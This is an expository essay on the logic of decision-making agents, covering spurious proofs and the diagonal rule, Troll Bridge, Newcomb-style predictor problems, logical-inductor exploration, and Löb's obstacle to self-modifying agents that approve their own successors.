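Rice's theorem rules out a general test for some facts about all inputs. It concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. "Never returns GO on any input" is such a property. Take any program p that needs no input, and build an agent that runs p until it halts and then returns GO, whatever the light. This agent never returns GO exactly when p runs forever. A general test for the property would therefore settle whether p halts, and Turing proved that no program can do that for every p.

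If PA is sound, it follows that some agents never return GO on any input, but PA cannot prove that they never do. If an agent does return GO on some input, PA can prove it with a transcript of that run. If PA could also prove every true statement of the form "this agent never returns GO", a program could search for both proofs at once and would always find one, which would make it the general test already ruled out.

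Despite the theorem, a designer can still write an agent whose limits are easy to prove, as the traffic-light program shows. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents with finitely many possible inputs and a fixed time limit, since one can run such an agent on each input in turn. For these agents, the obstacle is the number of inputs. Twenty on-off sensors give about a million, which a computer can check. A black-and-white camera with a thousand pixels gives about 10³⁰¹, so a proof has to treat many inputs together. Comparing policies takes far more computation. With twenty on-off sensors and two actions, the number of policies has more than 315,000 digits, so nobody could run UDT1.1 as McAllister defines it even for this small machine. Demski and Garrabrant add that choosing in advance makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, while a realistic agent has to be able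 to think of possibilities it had not considered before.

Inputs can also depend on the policy. For example, a predictor may tell the agent what it expects the agent to do. If the agent would defy every prediction, it never receives an accurate one. If it would comply with several, the predictor can choose among them. The agent can still prove "if I hear 1, I do 2", because this is a fact about its code whether or not it ever hears 1. But it can't work out which inputs are likely before it knows how it would respond to them, as it could with a traffic light, whose color doesn't depend on its policy.

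Hardware raises a different difficulty, since a proof about source code does not cover the machine that runs it. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) study an agent that plans by choosing a policy for every possible history of actions and observations. The environment contains the agent and may alter its algorithm, so the agent might not take the actions it planned. They assume that the policy is deterministic but require the agent's model of the world to give every action a probability above zero, because otherwise the agent could not reason about the consequences of an action it had ruled out. They accept this mismatch between model and reality. Such an agent can prove at most "if the machine runs my code correctly, I stop", so its confidence that it will stop is limited by its confidence in the machine.

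An agent can fail to carry out its plan even on perfect hardware. It may plan today to do one thing if it observes x tomorrow, then observe x and do something else. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency and attribute it to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own actions. It can happen to an agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead, because each day the agent starts counting a payoff that was too far off to count the day before. An agent that plans up to one fixed final date avoids it. So to prove what it will do on seeing x, an agent has to reason about the code that will run tomorrow, including any part that makes new plans, and not only about today's plan.

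The agent's current code is also not enough if the agent can rewrite it. The new code is then one of the agent's outputs, and the current code determines when the change happens and what it will be. The traffic-light agent might prove that no input ever makes it change its response to red. If its rewrites aren't restricted in this way, it has to prove what each possible replacement would do, which means relying on a successor's reasoning. If somebody else rewrites the code, the original contains no information about the new version, and the agent's proofs hold only until the change.

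## Whether an agent can be kept from proving its action before it decides

Unknown inputs do not stop an agent from proving which policy it will choose, so preventing spurious proofs requires another method. The best-known is the diagonal rule, which says that if the agent proves it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. In April 2011 Nesov stated it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Later that year, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev built an agent around the rule, which he called playing chicken with the universe. He proved that the agent does well in Newcomb's problem.

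### The rule with an oracle

Like Benson-Tilsen's agent, Slepnev's consults an imaginary oracle, in this case a halting oracle, which correctly determines whether any given program halts. Slepnev meant the agent as a definition of good choice. The agent uses the oracle only to find out what PA proves. A program that goes through all PA proofs and stops if it reaches a proof of P will halt exactly when PA proves P, so the agent can use the oracle to learn in one step whether P has a proof of any length.

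The agent then follows three steps:

1. If PA proves, for some action a, that the agent does not return a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u for which PA proves "if `agent()` returns a, `world()` returns u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

In Newcomb's problem, action 1 is to take the closed box alone and action 2 is to take both boxes. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, sets out the four payoffs for a predictor that has the agent's source code:

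| | Agent takes the closed box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor foresaw the closed box alone | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Predictor foresaw both | 0 | 1,000 |

If the predictor is always right, only two cells can occur, in which the agent either takes one box and gets a million or takes both and gets a thousand. The usual argument for taking both is that it pays 1,000 more in each row. Slepnev uses two lemmas to prove that his agent takes the million.

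*Lemma 1: PA proves that action 1 brings 1,000,000 and that action 2 brings 1,000.* Both statements follow from the code of `world()`, whatever the agent's code is.

*Lemma 2: PA proves no other payoff for either action.* Suppose PA also proved that action 1 brings 42. Action 1 can't bring both 42 and a million, so PA would prove that the agent does not return 1. Step 1 would then make the agent return 1, so PA would have proved something false, which a sound system never does.

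So step 2 finds exactly two payoffs, and step 3 returns action 1. The argument for Lemma 2 works for any action in any problem. A proof that the agent rejects an action would make the agent take it, so a sound system contains no such proof, and the agent never takes an action for this reason.

Slepnev first wrote that such a proof would make the system inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. The distinction matters here because this agent consults an oracle, whereas PA can prove the output of any ordinary program that halts. A transcript of the agent's run would contain lines such as "PA does not prove that the agent rejects action 1", and PA cannot prove a line of that kind without proving its own consistency. PA has no proof of this 2011 agent's action at any length, whereas the action of Slepnev's 2010 agent had a proof that was too long for the agent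 to find. PA cannot prove Lemma 2 either, although an outside observer who trusts PA can.

The oracle also removes the length limit from the 2010 design. Slepnev disliked that limit because nothing in the universe's code determines what it should be. Step 2 is the weak point. One reader suggested counting an action's payoff as 0 when PA proves none. Slepnev agreed this would run but did not want to call the result optimal. He had no good solution for universes where PA proves no payoff for an action, which often come from games between players in different positions.

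### The same protection without a separate rule

Benson-Tilsen's agent gets this protection by checking the highest payoff first. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a simpler procedure built on the same idea. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for an action that PA proves leads to each one, and takes the first such action it finds. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that PA never proves that the procedure rejects a given action.

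Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, add an exception for cases where the agent first considers another action that really does lead to the best outcome. Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem the agent considers the 10 dollars first. PA proves that returning 10 brings 10, the best outcome on the list, so the agent returns 10. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it also proves that the agent does not return 5. The agent can safely know its choice here, because nothing it might prove about returning 5 could beat the outcome it has already found.

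The protection does not extend to other programs. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and someone applies the procedure to a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program does not return Med, and hence that if it returns Med, it gets 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it identifies Med as the program's best action. Nothing prevents this proof, because the program will not return Med in response to it. Soares and Fallenstein take this as a sign that provable conditionals may be the wrong account of what would happen.

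### The rule without an oracle

An agent with no oracle only has to stay ignorant of its action until it decides. In 2012, Vladimir_Nesov worked out how long that must last. Let L be the length of the longer of the two proofs in Lemma 1, and let N be the number of steps the agent needs to check every proof up to length L, in order of length. The agent will have found both proofs by step N. Before deciding, it searches for N steps, and if it finds a proof that it will take some action, it takes a different one.

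This keeps the agent from predicting its action too early, but it does not yet rule out a spurious payoff. Suppose that within N steps the search also found a proof that action 1 brings nothing. That proof and the proof that action 1 brings a million are each at most L long. Combined, they give a proof slightly longer than 2L that the agent does not return 1. The search may not reach this longer proof within N steps, and then the rule never applies.

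Nesov therefore extends the protected search to M steps, enough to check every proof slightly longer than 2L. If the agent found a spurious payoff in its first N steps, the refutation would turn up during the protected search, the agent would return 1, and the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system therefore gives the agent no spurious payoff in those steps. PA still proves what this agent returns, but only by a proof that the protected search doesn't reach.

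This version can run in principle, but an exhaustive search would take far too long in practice. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and an L of only 100, there are about 10³⁴⁰ strings of length 2L.

A commenter, endoself, made a more basic objection. The search limit is part of the agent's code, so raising it could lengthen the proofs that determine L. Nesov accepted that this could happen, though it does not in his example because the proofs in Lemma 1 ignore the agent's code. In general, the designer needs a value of L that is still large enough after M has been set from it. Such a value is not guaranteed to exist when the proofs have to analyse the agent itself, for instance to show that a differently written predictor gives the same output.

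### A false conditional that the rule does not catch

The diagonal rule removes conditionals that PA proves by refuting their first half. Some misleading conditionals have a different source, and proof length once seemed like a way to detect them. A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post proposed calling "if P, then Q" silly when its shortest proof refutes P or proves Q outright. Someone warned in reply that a maliciously chosen formal system could make the wrong proofs the short ones.

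Scott Garrabrant later conjectured, informally, that proof length does give the right answer. If "if X, then Y" has a much shorter proof than "if X, then not Y", then Y is what would really happen if X were true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* answers with two short programs:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        if PA is consistent: return 10
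        return 0
    return 5

def agent():
    if PA proves "agent() = 1 → world() = 10": return 1
    return 2
```

PA proves that action 1 brings 0, although one would expect 10 since PA is consistent. To see this, let T be PA plus the assumption that the agent returns 1 and the payoff is not 0.

1. In T, PA is consistent, because otherwise `world()` would have returned 0.
2. In T, the agent returned 1, so PA proves "if the agent returns 1, the world returns 10". PA can check that this proof exists. It therefore also proves that the agent returns 1, and that the world returns 10.
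3. Since PA is consistent, it does not also prove "if the agent returns 1, the world returns 0". This means that PA does not refute T's assumption, or in other words that T is consistent.
4. So T proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem T is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the assumption, which gives ⊢ "if the agent returns 1, the world returns 0".

The agent's search fails, so it returns 2 and gets 5. PA proves that action 1 yields 0 but not that it yields 10. Garrabrant's conjecture implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent.

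If the agent searches proofs of up to n characters, the misleading proof is only about log n characters long. PA can also prove that action 1 brings 10, by tracing the agent's run until it returns 2, but that proof is longer than n characters.

The diagonal rule would not help this agent. PA cannot prove that the agent rejects action 1, because the search would succeed if PA were inconsistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* locates the fault in step 2, which reasons backwards from the action to the successful search that caused it. Causal models avoid this backward reasoning by cutting the links between an action and its causes before working out what follows from the action, but logic has no established way to cut those links.

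### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem, whose results are due to Sam Eisenstat, turns the same structure against an agent that does use the diagonal rule. The agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route worth 0. Crossing is worth 10, but a troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, the bridge is safe. With an oracle for PA, the agent follows these rules:

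- If PA proves that the agent does not cross, cross.
- Otherwise, if PA proves that crossing brings 10, cross.
- Otherwise, do not cross.

Let P be "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves P, and that the agent crosses.
2. If it crossed under the first rule, PA proves that it does not cross. If it crossed under the second, PA proves that crossing brings 10 and, by P, that crossing brings −10, so again PA proves that it does not cross.
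3. But a proof that the agent does not cross makes it cross, and PA can verify this. So PA proves both that the agent crosses and that it does not.
4. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. This reasoning takes place in PA, so ⊢ □P → P, and by Löb's theorem ⊢ P.

The agent doesn't cross the bridge because it has proved that crossing would destroy it. This decision is defensible, since the agent acts only on proofs and can't prove that the bridge is safe without being able to prove that PA is consistent. Its reason is harder to accept, because it treats crossing as making PA inconsistent.

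In a second version, the mistake is in the decision itself. The agent assigns probability 0 to anything PA refutes. If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses. Otherwise, if its probability of not crossing is 0, it doesn't cross. If neither is 0, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff and stays off the bridge in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because its probability of crossing was 0.

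Suppose again that PA proves P and that the agent crosses. It expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying off, so it can only have crossed because its probability of crossing was 0, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. As before, this gives ⊢ □P → P, so ⊢ P, and the agent stays off.

An agent that weighs risks should accept a small chance of an explosion for a likely gain of 10, but this agent is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion reduced its score by only a millionth of a point, because the argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

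The proof depends on details such as what the agent does in a tie, but if the designer changes them, the troll's rule can be changed to match. A fairer objection is that the troll punishes the agent for its reasoning rather than its action, which few real environments do. Troll Bridge is therefore weak evidence that agents will run into trouble in practice, but it still counts against the claim that the diagonal rule gives correct conditionals.

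Troll Bridge is also a reply to a defence of the rule in the comments on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*. The defender imagines an agent that does the opposite of whatever it proves it will do. This agent can't prove itself sound, and an unsound agent might take the 5 dollars, so it gives some probability to taking them. The defender concludes that the agent can estimate what the 5 dollars are worth. But that estimate comes entirely from cases in which the agent's logic has failed, and in Troll Bridge those are exactly the cases in which the bridge blows up. Dropping the rule wouldn't help, because the ordinary spurious proofs would return, and they arise even without a troll.

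### An agent that can simulate its predictor

Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which more computing power seems to leave the agent worse off. The predictor has little computing power, and the agent has enough to simulate it. Once the agent knows whether the closed box is full, it gains another thousand dollars by taking both boxes. The predictor can work this out in general terms, so it leaves the box empty.

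*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* examines two formal cases. Both use Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound. The agent looks first for a proof that some action yields 1,001,000, then for 1,000,000, then for 1,000, and takes the first action it finds a proof for.

| Predictor's search | Agent's search | Agent's choice | Payoff |
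|---|---|---|---|
| All proofs in PA | ZFC proofs up to a length limit | Closed box | 1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to a length limit | All proofs in PA | Both boxes | 1,000 |

In the first case the agent's run is finite, so PA can prove what the agent does, and the predictor will find out. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The agent can therefore prove that taking only the closed box brings a million. It can't prove that any action brings 1,001,000, so it takes only the closed box.

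In the second case the predictor's run is finite and the agent can trace it. The best result the agent can prove comes from taking both boxes, which brings 1,001,000 if the box is full and 1,000 if it is empty, so it takes both either way. The predictor proves this quickly and leaves the box empty.

A comment on the post argues that the second agent may be right to take both boxes, because PA cannot prove that the predictor's stronger system is consistent. The result is still awkward, since this agent proves "if I take one box, I get nothing" and has no proof that one box would bring a million.

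Soares and Fallenstein describe a game from Slepnev in which a human and an agent each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the amount they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The human knows only that the agent is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. The human gets more, despite being the weaker player, because his choice does not depend on the agent's.

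Vladimir_Nesov proposed applying the diagonal rule to the predictor's output as well. In this setup, the predictor fills the box only if it proves that the agent will take one box. The agent first spends a short time, M steps, searching for a proof that the predictor has filled the box, and takes both boxes if it finds one. It cannot find one within M steps, because it would then take both boxes, while a filled box requires a correct proof that it takes only one. The agent may still be able to prove the conditional it needs: if it takes one box, the box is full.

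Wei Dai objected that if the predictor does fill the box, a proof by simulation must exist. Nesov replied that the agent decides before it reaches that proof, and that deciding early might also make the agent simple enough for a weak predictor to understand. Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world it should avoid predicting. Nesov answered tentatively that it might avoid predicting all sorts of facts. He listed as an open problem how to prove that his agent and predictor both settle on one box.

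### Other ways to block the proof

A designer can leave the agent's source code out of the prover's axioms instead of having the agent threaten to defy a proof. A comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* considers this setup, in which `agent()` is, to the prover, the name of an unknown number. The argument from Löb's theorem can't begin, because it needs the step "if P has a proof, the agent returns 5", which comes from the agent's code. Slepnev's form of Newcomb's problem is still solvable, because Lemma 1 uses only the code of the world.

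The drawback is that the prover can no longer recognise a differently written copy of the agent. Recognising such copies was Benson-Tilsen's reason for using such conditionals. A comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* makes a similar point about replacing the agent with an equivalent program that the proof system can't understand. The replacement requires finding every instance of the agent in the world, which is the hard part of the problem.

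*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes that the agent reason about modified copies of itself. The agent numbers its decisions and, for decision 7, for example, considers one copy for each action. Each copy is identical to the original except that it takes its assigned action immediately when it reaches decision 7. If the agent can prove that one copy does best, it takes that copy's action. In the five-and-ten problem, the two copies provably get 5 and 10 dollars, and neither proof involves what the original will do.

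In Newcomb's problem, this method has the same weakness as putting each action directly into the world program, because the prediction doesn't change with the action. The copy that takes both boxes then gets a thousand more whatever the opaque box contains, so the agent takes both boxes and ends up with a thousand.

Another design lets the agent know its choice beforehand. The agent lists the programs that the world program calls and tries to prove which of them return the same output as itself. It replaces each of those programs with a candidate action, runs the resulting world program for each candidate, and chooses the action with the best result. Because it never reasons from "if I return 10", a proof that it returns 5 doesn't change the value it calculates for returning 10. It could even simulate a weak predictor, prove that the prediction matches its own output, and still take one box.

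This works when the calls are easy to pick out. If the world's code is scrambled, the agent has to look for a rule that provably gives the right payoff as a function of its action, and several rules may qualify. In Newcomb's problem, "the payoff is 1,000 whatever I do" is true of an agent that takes both boxes. If the agent finds that rule first, it has no reason to prefer one box, and by taking both it makes the rule true. An agent that has proved it returns 2 can also prove that it agrees with every unrelated program that happens to return 2, so it would replace those too.

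### Probabilities in place of proofs

All these agents need to prove what each action leads to, which they can seldom do in a complicated world. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a market in which traders buy and sell contracts that pay 1 if a statement is true, and the price of a contract serves as the statement's probability. Each day a separate process proves more statements, and the contracts on them pay out. The prices must prevent any trader with a reasonably fast strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

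In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant considers an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem every day. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its payoff conditional on taking the 5 and on taking the 10, then takes whichever has the higher estimate. With some logical inductors, it takes the 5 forever instead of learning to take the 10.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. It bets that the agent will receive 5 if it takes the 5, and almost nothing if it takes the 10. Both bets are conditional contracts, which are void if the condition is false. The agent believes the prices and takes the 5. The trader's first bet was accurate and its second is void, so it loses nothing and makes the same bets the next day. Nobody can profit by correcting the price for the 10, because the agent never takes it.

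It is an extreme assumption that an adversarial trader dominates the market. A reply under the post defends it, arguing that the market's behaviour is too hard to analyse precisely, so researchers look at the worst case and expect it to correspond to real problems. Another comment notes that a modified inductor, which gives probability 1 to everything already proved, would handle this example. The example represents harder cases in which the agent must generalise from experience because it cannot prove the payoffs.

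Conditional estimates are unreliable for rare actions even without a market, as Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic-ray example showed. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.001 to taking the best action, and 0.0009 of that comes from cases where a fault has damaged the agent. Its estimate of that action's value then mostly reflects how well damaged agents do.

The usual fix is random exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with some small probability ε. Garrabrant treats this as the counterpart of the diagonal rule, since both stop the agent from being certain that it will reject an action. With exploration, the agent sometimes takes the 10, so the trader's bad bets lose money and the price corrects itself. Garrabrant's agent then learns to take the 10 in all but at most a fraction ε of cases.

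An agent that explores will sometimes take a disastrous action if it makes many decisions. Garrabrant considers it a more serious problem that an action can have different effects when the agent takes it by exploration than when the agent takes it by choice.

Suppose the agent receives the 5 or 10 dollars it takes, plus a bonus of 100 dollars times the probability that the market assigns to its taking the 5. Suppose it also explores 1% of the time, departing from its usual choice. An agent that usually takes the 5 gets about 5 + 99 = 104 dollars, while one that usually takes the 10 gets about 10 + 1 = 11. But the market can't predict when the agent will explore, so on any given day the bonus is the same whichever action the agent takes. The agent therefore learns from exploring that taking the 10 earns it 5 dollars more, so it settles on the 10 and loses most of the bonus.

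The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If the agent starts out cooperating, the opponent doesn't expect its random defections, so they earn the agent a high reward. The agent then learns to defect, and the opponent comes to expect defection.

Readers of Slepnev's 2011 post had met this difficulty in Newcomb's problem. One suggested assuming a small chance that a random program replaces the agent. If the agent normally takes both boxes, and the replacement happens independently in the real choice and in the predictor's simulation, then almost every time the agent takes one box, the predictor has predicted that it would take both, so taking one box looks worthless. The method gives the right answer if the replacement happens in both runs together, but someone replied that this assumption was too strong.

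A predictor powerful enough to foresee the exploration removes this problem, because exploring the 5 then earns the bonus, but Garrabrant shows that another problem remains. Suppose the agent sees a random bit that the predictor does not know. If the bit is 1, the agent receives a large reward when the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 on seeing 0. The best policy is to take the 10 on seeing 1 and the 5 on seeing 0. But the agent learns to take the 10 every time, because it cannot get the large reward when it sees 0, and when it sees 1 it can no longer affect what it would have done on 0. Choosing a policy before seeing the bit would solve this, but the agent would have to go back to the beliefs it held before it saw the bit, and Garrabrant knows of no way to do that with a logical inductor.

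Exploration doesn't get the agent across Troll Bridge either, if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore. If PA proved that crossing brings −10, the agent would cross only to explore or because its logic had failed. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, so crossing would bring −10, and Löb's theorem applies again. An agent using a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each day, until it notices this proof and stops. A simpler learning agent that does no logical reasoning keeps crossing if it starts out expecting the crossing to go well.

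## Whether an agent can rely on what its later self will prove

An agent that makes many decisions has to form expectations about its future ones. It may be deciding whether to keep running unchanged, rewrite part of its code, or build another program and hand over its work. In each case, a later agent will act on proofs that the present one has not seen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this situation in a 2013 draft paper, and Yudkowsky introduced it to LessWrong readers in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They call an agent "tiling", after the repeating pattern of tiles on a floor, if it approves building agents very similar to itself, with the same goals, that would in turn approve similar agents.

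Yudkowsky wanted proofs because small risks add up. Suppose tests show that each modification has a 99.9% chance of leaving an agent's goals intact, and that failures are independent. The chance that a thousand modifications all succeed is then only about 37%. If the axioms are true, the thousandth proof is as reliable as the first, so risk doesn't accumulate this way with proofs. He applied this argument only to potentially catastrophic changes made in the predictable environment of a computer chip.

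### One valve and one safety claim

Suppose an agent controls a valve, and must decide today whether to leave itself in charge tomorrow. Let S be the statement "the pipe can take full pressure". S is a fact about the plant that PA can express, and it doesn't depend on whether the valve opens. Tomorrow's agent will follow this rule:

```
def tomorrow():
    search for a PA proof of S
    if the search finds one: open the valve
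```

Today's agent also acts only on PA proofs. It will leave the rule in charge if it can prove "if the valve opens, the pipe can take full pressure".

1. The code opens the valve only after finding a proof of S. PA can verify this, so ⊢ open → □S.
2. Today's agent wants ⊢ open → S.
3. To get from step 1 to step 2, it needs □S → S, "if S is provable, then S".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □S → S only if it already proves S.

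No other route avoids step 4. The valve opens exactly when S has a proof, so "open → S" and "□S → S" are equivalent in PA. Today's agent can therefore approve the rule only if it can prove S, which is the work it was leaving to tomorrow's agent. If S is provable but the agent hasn't found a proof, looking for a proof of □S → S doesn't let it avoid proving S, because Löb's argument would turn any such proof into a proof of S.

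The obstacle also affects pipes that are known to be weak. Suppose today's agent has proved that the pipe will burst under full pressure, and it knows that tomorrow's agent will open the valve only on a proof of S, the statement that the pipe is strong. Since S is false, it shouldn't have a proof, so the valve should stay shut. But to prove this, today's agent would have to prove ¬□S, and PA can't prove that any statement is unprovable in PA, as the example of DefectBot showed.

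A real successor would choose among many actions, and its maker may be unable to list them. The maker then needs "if the successor proves that action b is safe, then b is safe" for every b. It can't check the actions one at a time instead, because it builds a successor partly to find actions it couldn't find or check itself. Demski and Garrabrant call the study of this kind of trust Vingean reflection. They observe that the maker has all the power in one sense, because it decides what to build, but that in another sense its much more intelligent successor has the power.

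The maker also cannot state its trust in a single sentence such as "everything my successor proves is true", because arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The maker needs a separate sentence, "if P is provable, then P", for each statement P. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) notes that Löb's theorem rules out proving them all.

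### What today's agent can still prove

The obstacle concerns the step from "proved safe" to "safe". It leaves many facts about later actions provable:

| Statement about tomorrow | Can today's agent prove it in PA? |
|---|---|
| The valve opens only if PA proves S | Yes, from the code |
| The valve stays shut while the gauge reads above 100 | Yes, if the code checks the gauge before it opens the valve |
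| If PA proves only true statements about the pipe, the valve opens only if the pipe is strong enough | Yes |
| If the valve opens, the pipe is strong enough | Only if it can prove that the pipe is strong enough |
| The valve stays shut, when the pipe is provably too weak | No, if the search has no length limit |

The second row is the most useful for a designer. A test written into the code limits what the later agent does even if that agent's proof system is unsound. Today's agent can prove that the limit will hold as long as the code stays in place and runs correctly. However, such tests cover only the dangers the designer thought of, and the later agent was supposed to judge new ones.

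The third row is a conditional, and the agent cannot prove its first half. Human engineers who trust PA can accept that half and conclude that the rule is safe. The obstacle therefore doesn't show that the later agent is dangerous, or that nobody can have good reason to trust it.

### Why each successor must be weaker

A maker can trust its successor's proofs if it uses a stronger system than its successor does. Let PA₁ be PA plus, for every statement P, the axiom "if PA proves P, then P". An agent that reasons in PA₁ can approve the valve rule immediately and can also prove that the valve stays shut if the pipe is too weak. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the agent uses PA₁ to reason about proofs in PA rather than in PA₁.

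For a claim like S, which a finite calculation can check, the maker needs only to add "PA is consistent" to PA. If S were false, the calculation would give a PA proof of its negation, so a PA proof of S would make PA inconsistent.

But in either case the successor uses PA, so it can't approve another agent that also uses PA. If PA₂ adds trust in PA₁, PA₃ adds trust in PA₂, and so on, an agent that starts with PA₃ can build one with PA₂, which can build one with PA₁, which can build one with PA. The descent can continue below PA, since PA proves the soundness of systems with only limited induction, but those systems prove less than PA does.

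Starting with a stronger system doesn't prevent the descent. Suppose the first agent uses a system that includes all of PA₁, PA₂, PA₃ and so on. It can approve a successor that uses PAₙ for any n, but it has to pick an n, and n generations later there are no weaker systems left in the series. If each decision counts as a new generation and the agent decides once a second, the systems run out in less than twelve days when n is a million.

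That figure exaggerates the practical problem, because a designer can write 10¹⁰⁰ almost as easily as a million. A more serious problem is that each successor in the chain must use weaker axioms than the agent before it. The agent wants a successor that reasons better, but it can't approve one that uses the same axioms as the agent, let alone one that has found good reasons to add new ones.

By Löb's theorem, adding "if this system proves P, then P" to a system for every P makes it inconsistent. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) describes a danger that remains when a policy for accepting claims includes "if this policy accepts P, then P" for only some P. The policy ends up accepting each such P. An attacker could therefore construct a risky claim that becomes true when the policy accepts it, and the policy would have to accept it.

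### The same system in every generation

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that approve successors with the same proof system, and they found partial ways to get them. One of these, parametric polymorphism, adds a constant K to the language of PA. K stands for some whole number, but no axiom specifies which. For each property φ of numbers, the system also has this axiom:

*If K > 0, and this system proves φ(K), then φ(K − 1).*

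The agent's goal also has to mention K. The agent proves "no pipe bursts in the next K steps" instead of proving that an action is safe forever. Suppose that in the first step it does something it can check directly and then hands over to an identical agent.

1. If K = 0, there are no steps to check and the claim is true.
2. If K > 0, the agent checks the first step itself.
3. The later agent will act only after proving, in the same system, that no pipe bursts in the K steps after the handover.
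4. The axiom turns this into a guarantee for K − 1 steps after the handover. With the first step, that makes K steps from now.

The agent can therefore approve its copy, and the copy can approve another in the same way. The system is also sound whatever number K stands for. If K is 0, the axiom has no effect, so everything the system proves is true for K = 0. That makes the axiom true for K = 1, so everything the system proves is true for K = 1, and so on for each larger K.

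In return, the agent gives up knowing how far its guarantee extends. It can't even prove that K is greater than 0. Someone outside who trusts the system can replace K with a million and conclude that no pipe bursts in a million steps, but the agent can't. In the valve example, it proves only that if K > 0 and the valve opens, the pipe is strong enough.

In the comments on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a forum post about extending the method, one reader concluded that the chain must still be finite because some agent would eventually discover that K is too small. A reply pointed out that the agents never discover anything about K, and that an agent of this kind can always build another. According to the same discussion, the first agents shown to tile were satisficers, followed by meliorizers, but nobody had shown the same for an agent that finds the best plan.

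Yudkowsky wrote that the paper's agents are very far from how a realistic AI would work, and that two harder questions remained open: how agents that reason with probabilities could tile, and what rule agents with limited computing power should follow. One commenter objected that this model was only one of perhaps 10¹⁰ equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, so work on it was unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky compared the paper to a description of perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a description doesn't produce a chess program, but he thought anyone who couldn't give it was confused about the game. He also thought a definite model lets people state exactly what it fails to do. This is a good defence of the model as a starting point, but it doesn't answer the commenter's question of whether other work would reduce the risk more.

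### Dropping a premise of Löb's theorem

Löb's proof needs a self-referential sentence and three facts about provability. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) looks for a logic of knowledge and belief that avoids the theorem by dropping one of those facts.

If □ means "the agent knows", then "□P implies □□P" means that if the agent knows P, it knows that it knows P. Philosophers call this positive introspection. The standard logics of knowledge include or imply it, along with the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. Ahrenbach points out that if such a logic also allows the self-referential sentences in Löb's proof, the agent knows every statement. The usual logic of belief fails in a similar way if it requires the agent's beliefs to be consistent.

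Ahrenbach considers instead giving up the principle that whatever an agent knows is true, but thinks this would need a philosophical defence he isn't prepared to give. His two logics therefore keep true knowledge and consistent belief, and drop positive introspection. In the first, the agent believes P only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows P. In the second, it needs only some evidence that it might know P.

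An agent with such a logic would know that whatever it comes to know is true, which is what the agent with the valve wanted. But an agent that searches for proofs can't drop the premise □P → □□P, as these logics do, because when □ means provability in PA, the premise is a fact about arithmetic. Ahrenbach presents the logics as a model of humanlike reasoners and a complement to Critch's work on programs.

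The logics also have a problem with self-reference that dropping introspection doesn't solve. Let D be a sentence for which the logic proves "D if and only if the agent does not know D".

1. Suppose the agent knows D. Then D is true, so the agent does not know D. This is a contradiction, so the agent does not know D.
2. By the definition of D, this proves D.
3. In Ahrenbach's logics, the agent knows everything the logic proves. So it knows D, which contradicts step 1.

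Richard Montague published a general form of this argument in 1963, which assumes that whatever is known is true but does not assume positive introspection. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for humanlike agents must allow self-referential sentences, and D is such a sentence. The logics are therefore safe from Löb's theorem only in a language that excludes the sentences that made the theorem a threat. The argument does not refute the logics' account of belief, since beliefs can be false, but an agent that trusts its later beliefs needs them to be more than consistent.

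### Limiting the length of proofs

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard argues that designers can avoid the mathematical problems of infinite sets by defining AI systems with finite sets, which are adequate for a finite universe. For the valve, this suggests limiting tomorrow's search to proofs of at most k characters. Today's agent can then prove that the rule is safe by checking every possible proof within that limit. If one of them proves S, then S is true, and if none does, the valve stays shut.

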